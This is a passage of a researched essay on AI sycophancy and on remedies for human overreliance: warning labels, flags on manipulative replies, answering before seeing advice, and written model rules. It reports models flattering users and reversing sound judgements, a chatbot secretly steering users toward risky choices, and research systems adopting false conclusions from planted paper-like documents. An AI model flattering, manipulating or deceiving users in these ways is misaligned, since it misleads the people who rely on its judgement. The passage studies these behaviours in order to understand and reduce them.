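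### Models trained to be warm

Training for a friendly tone can change a model's verdicts even without a reward for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI replies from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

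The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not damaged them in general. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

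A 2025 version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* also reports on two models that were only instructed to be warm. Their accuracy fell too, but by less and not as consistently as in the models trained to be warm. A founder who asks a chatbot to be encouraging might therefore get a less accurate assessment as well as a kinder one.

An ordinary chatbot writes its own arguments, unlike the assistant in the flood-budget experiment, so warmth can change the content of its answers. Among people, warmth may be a fair sign of good intentions, but in these models it came with more mistakes. The study compared differently trained models, so it does not show that a model's warmer replies are less accurate than the same model's cooler ones. All five models also date from 2024.

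### Sycophancy in newer models

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested 17 models, some much newer. They asked whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again, with the user stating the opposite preference but giving no argument for it. The share of answers that models reversed ranged from 5.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 56 per cent for a small, older model from Mistral. More capable models generally reversed fewer answers.

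Some reversals may be reasonable, because a user's preference is relevant to whether a hobby or a way of studying is good for that user, though it is not evidence about pollution. The models reversed in 39 per cent of cases on education and only 7 per cent on the environment. The highest rates may therefore overstate how often models change their judgements improperly, although the lowest show that newer models can maintain them.

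A model that does well on one test of sycophancy may do badly on another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, but that it was still substantially so on a test of open-ended personal advice. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on the advice test. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they disagreed about which behaviours count. Conlon and Schwardmann found that models still favour the user's leaning, with no clear trend since 2024, which also suggests that the subtler forms of sycophancy have lasted.

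### Paper-like sources and AI research systems

AI systems that write sourced reports can also give too much weight to presentation. "Deep research" systems search for information over many steps and then write a long report, so one of them is a likely author of the founder's sourced assessment. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it that looked like research papers, blogs, news articles or social-media posts. They added these documents to the material available to six combinations of research software and language model, and to Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows how often the final report adopted the false conclusion.

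| Style of the false documents | Average of the six combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Without the false documents, none of the six combinations reached the false conclusions. With them, the six adopted the conclusions more often when the document named a high-status institution (61.0 per cent) than when it named a low-status one (46.2 per cent). For Gemini, the rates were 54 and 8 per cent.

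The systems could spot the errors. All three language models in the six combinations had identified every one of these documents as misleading when Zhu and colleagues asked them to check each one with a search engine. They did not check the documents as carefully while writing a report.

Preferring papers to social-media posts is normally sensible, because a paper takes more work and usually passes through review. Here a language model wrote both, so the paper format was not evidence of that work. The paper-style documents may also have contained more apparent data and detail, so the systems may have been responding to false evidence as well as to style. A founder who opens the sources in such a report could find a document that looks like a paper and supports the claim, but would still need to find out whether anyone had done the research.

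## Warnings, delays and rules for how models give feedback

A remedy for overreliance can fail by leaving people as ready as before to accept wrong advice, or by making them reject right advice too. A fall in trust doesn't show which of these has happened. Suppose an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. A remedy prevents errors in $x$ per cent of the cases where the AI is wrong, but causes new ones in $y$ per cent of the cases where it is right. People's overall accuracy improves only if

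$$(1-a)\,x > a\,y$$

$x$ has to be more than four times $y$ for an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and more than 19 times $y$ for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. A warning that helps people use a less accurate system can therefore do harm when it is added to a more accurate one.

### Labels on a sycophantic chatbot

A label is the easiest remedy to add. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels in an experiment with 2,610 people. Each person talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own life, and the model was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The label stayed in a banner above the chat for all eight turns. The first label read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you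 even when you are wrong", and the third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

The plain AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the two warnings relative to no banner, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals for the last two rows.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
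| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence on them. The evidence that warnings don't reduce its influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right were nearly as large as those on perceived objectivity, but fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations.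 The effect on belief in being right did not meet that standard for either warning, and the effect on willingness to repair the relationship met it only for the longer one.

A large benefit is unlikely, though. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the most favourable end of the intervals would correspond to a change of 0.3 points. By comparison, in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to an affirming chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.03 points, than people who talked to a disapproving one.

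The experiment also doesn't show how much influence the chatbot had for a warning to remove. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, and someone who ignored it completely would have gone back to the opinion they arrived with, which may already have been that they were in the right. No group saw a warning above a balanced chatbot, so we don't know whether the label would make people dismiss sound advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot improved people's accuracy on questions with right answers, perhaps because users were already allowing for its bias. If so, a warning might lead them to discount its advice a second time.

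### Knowing about the bias

A warning may offer limited protection even to someone who takes it seriously. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues at MIT. In this model, a perfectly rational user who knows that the AI may be sycophantic, and who sees only true information, can still drift into false beliefs. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that the researchers compared this to a trial, where a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to present can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor is doing this.

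The prosecutor's trick also works with business plans. Suppose 30 plans in 100 are good, and founders will launch only if their plan has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. Without advice, no founder launches. If an AI praises all 30 good plans and 30 of the 70 bad ones, a praised plan has a 50 per cent chance of being good, so 60 founders launch, half of them with bad plans. This happens even if every founder knows the AI's policy in full. A warning that praise is weak evidence adds nothing they haven't already taken into account, and it doesn't identify which of the 60 plans are good. The example shows only that informed people can be steered. Their beliefs about the odds are still correct, unlike those of the users in the MIT model.

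Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two psychological reasons for their result. The warnings did not change how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared about them, and sycophancy may influence people through that feeling. People also tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves, so a general warning may not seem to apply to them.

Training has a similar problem. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The doctors in Pakistan took a course on checking AI output but still missed some planted errors. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on awareness. Vicente and Matute point out that it requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on AI too much.

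### Warnings about errors

Warnings that an AI makes mistakes have worked somewhat better. After their test of "80% correct" and "20% wrong", Vicente and Matute ran two experiments with a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". People again classified 60 images of fictional tissue samples, and the simulated AI was always wrong about the same kind of sample. In the first experiment, which had 198 participants, people who had read the warning got about 17 per cent of these samples wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for those who had not.

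The second experiment was a repeat with 243 people, a third of whom worked without AI. The error rates were 32 per cent with the warning and 35 per cent without it, which is no clear difference. People who worked without AI got only 4 per cent wrong, so almost all of the harm remained despite the warning. The results of the two experiments are compatible because each estimate is imprecise. Combining the published averages gives a reduction in the error rate of about 9 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 16.

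The warning may also have had an effect after the researchers switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake on 24 per cent of the relevant samples, compared with 15 per cent for the warned group and 6 per cent for people who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant in this phase, though Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias.

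In the earlier experiment, giving people an error rate did not make them do worse on samples where the AI was right. However, the task could hardly have revealed such harm, because people could classify the samples almost perfectly by looking at them, even if they ignored every recommendation. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

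The ease of the task may also explain why error warnings seem to work better than sycophancy warnings. People who distrust a label on a tissue sample can look at the cells and see which colour predominates, but to check a chatbot's view of a quarrel they have only their own side of the story. It is also harder to accept that an AI has flattered you than that it has mislabelled a sample, because you then have to consider that you treated a friend badly.

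A founder could use either kind of warning, depending on the claim. If a label prompts the founder to check whether the plan mentions customer interviews, they can reread the plan to find out. But they have nothing to check if the label is above the sentence "You have the drive to make this work."

The contrast is tentative because one set of experiments measured errors and the other measured opinions about personal conflicts. The error warning also made no clear difference in one of its two tests, and the intervals for the sycophancy warning include a small benefit.

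### Flags on particular replies

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that points out the suspect phrase in a chatbot's reply, rather than showing the same banner above every message. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them used an ordinary chat window. The others got a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden motive it might serve.

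People who saw the flags moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than people who did not. They also thought its advice was more biased and less actionable. The flags had a far larger effect than any banner, and they affected what people believed as well as what they thought of the chatbot.

Some of the 78 per cent may reflect the chatbot's behaviour rather than the users'. Smith and colleagues had instructed it to back off when someone resisted, so it would have argued less forcefully with a user who objected after seeing a flag. The chatbot also argued for things users didn't already believe, since they chose from the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. A flattering chatbot supports what its user already thinks, and those views may be harder to give up.

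The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, so it didn't test whether people would reject good advice that was flagged by mistake. In practice, mistaken flags would be common. The interface identified the chatbot's tactic from a plan the chatbot recorded before writing each reply, which no real manipulator would share. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance.

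An early version of the interface had a panel beside the chat with a running list of every tactic, but the 12 people who tried this version rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to the tags, which took no effort to read.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other remedies slow people down instead of informing them. Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues describe three versions that Buçinca and colleagues proposed in 2021. The interface can delay the AI's answer, show it only on request, or ask for the person's own answer first.

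Buçinca and colleagues found that having people decide before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance, but in the comparison condition people immediately saw both the answer and an explanation. Explanations can make people accept wrong advice, so part of the benefit may have come from leaving them out. Spillner and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both arrangements with and without explanations. In their student-support experiment, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high when people decided first as when they saw the advice immediately, whether or not there was an explanation.

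People who decided first spent longer on the study, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8, so they don't seem to have been careless. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first choice left people more open to the AI's suggestion. Those who decided first may also have agreed slightly more with the AI overall, which would mean that deciding first made people more receptive to its advice, right or wrong.

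Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people in Germany to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, a task like checking a passport. The participants had help from a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for only 26.5 per cent of those remaining pairs.

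Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between showing the model's answer automatically and showing it only on request. When the model was right, people made slightly more errors if they had to ask for its answer, because they often didn't ask. When it was wrong, they tended to make fewer errors if they had to ask, though this could be due to chance. People who did ask were more likely to follow the answer than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

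In another experiment, 86 people answered first on some pairs of photographs, saw the model's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their mind. Kokje and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance. People accepted wrong advice in 0.9 per cent of all decisions, compared with 2.12 per cent when the advice appeared alongside the photographs. But the lower figure leaves out pairs on which people made the same mistake as the model by themselves and so never saw its advice. The table includes those pairs and converts the published figures into the share of pairs that people got wrong.

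| When people answered | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| With the advice beside the photographs | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| After seeing advice that disagreed with them | 4.3% | 37.6% |

The last row gives people's final answers on all the pairs in that arrangement, including those where they agreed with the model from the start and so were shown nothing more. Compared with people's own first answers, wrong advice added about 3 points of errors when it appeared with the photographs and 12 when it appeared after a disagreement. Right advice removed about 5 and 6 points, respectively. Showing advice only after a disagreement seems to have made wrong advice more harmful and right advice a little more useful. This fits Spillner and colleagues' result better than the claim that this arrangement reduces overreliance.

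Overall accuracy was still about the same in both arrangements, at roughly 92 and 93 per cent, because the model was rarely wrong. It was wrong about only three of the pairs each person judged in each arrangement. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore uncertain, although the difference between the last two was statistically significant.

A founder may still find it worthwhile to write down their own opinion of the plan before reading the AI's, because they can see afterwards how far the AI moved them. But this evidence gives them little reason to expect that doing so will protect them from a wrong verdict.

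### Rules for the model

Developers can also change the feedback itself. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell models to avoid sycophancy and criticise users' work constructively, and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude models to be tactful without being dishonest. Both documents also ask models to express an appropriate degree of confidence.

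Written rules can change what a model says. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared a short instruction with a more elaborate procedure for reasoning about each request. The short instruction banned flattery and told the model not to go along with mistaken assumptions or endorse unfounded beliefs. It led to less sycophancy than the procedure in seven of the eight versions tested. The audit suggests that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify agreeing with the user.

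Users can also reduce sycophancy by changing their own wording. Research published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models are more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and more so when the user sounds certain or writes in the first person. Asking the model to turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A founder could ask "Does this plan show that people will pay for the product?" and leave out "I'm convinced that demand is strong".

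Both of these tested models without involving users. The closest test of such rules on people used the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain created. Its instructions resembled the companies' published rules. It had to judge claims on their merits, point out problems, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying respectful.

The instructions worked well against flattery but badly against the opposite bias. If a model ignored users' stated opinions of the work, its feedback would be more positive with the remark than without it in about half of comparisons. When users said they liked the work, the objective version's feedback was more positive in 65.2 per cent of comparisons, well below the ordinary model's 94.7 per cent. When users said they disliked it, the objective version's feedback was more positive in only 7.1 per cent and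 almost always became more negative. A founder who pretends to dislike the plan to get an honest opinion may therefore get an unfairly harsh one.

People who used the objective version wrote emails as good as everyone else's, so there is no sign that its bluntness made them reject useful suggestions. In separate policy discussions, other participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. Neither of Naveed and Fain's studies measured how often people accepted right and wrong advice, so the studies don't show whether the rules reduced overreliance.

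A model can also decline to take sides. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026), 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with sycophantic and neutral versions of an AI. The sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions but less open-minded. People felt supported by these replies but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. The study can't show that the neutral version led to better decisions, because it had so few participants and the dilemmas had no right answers.
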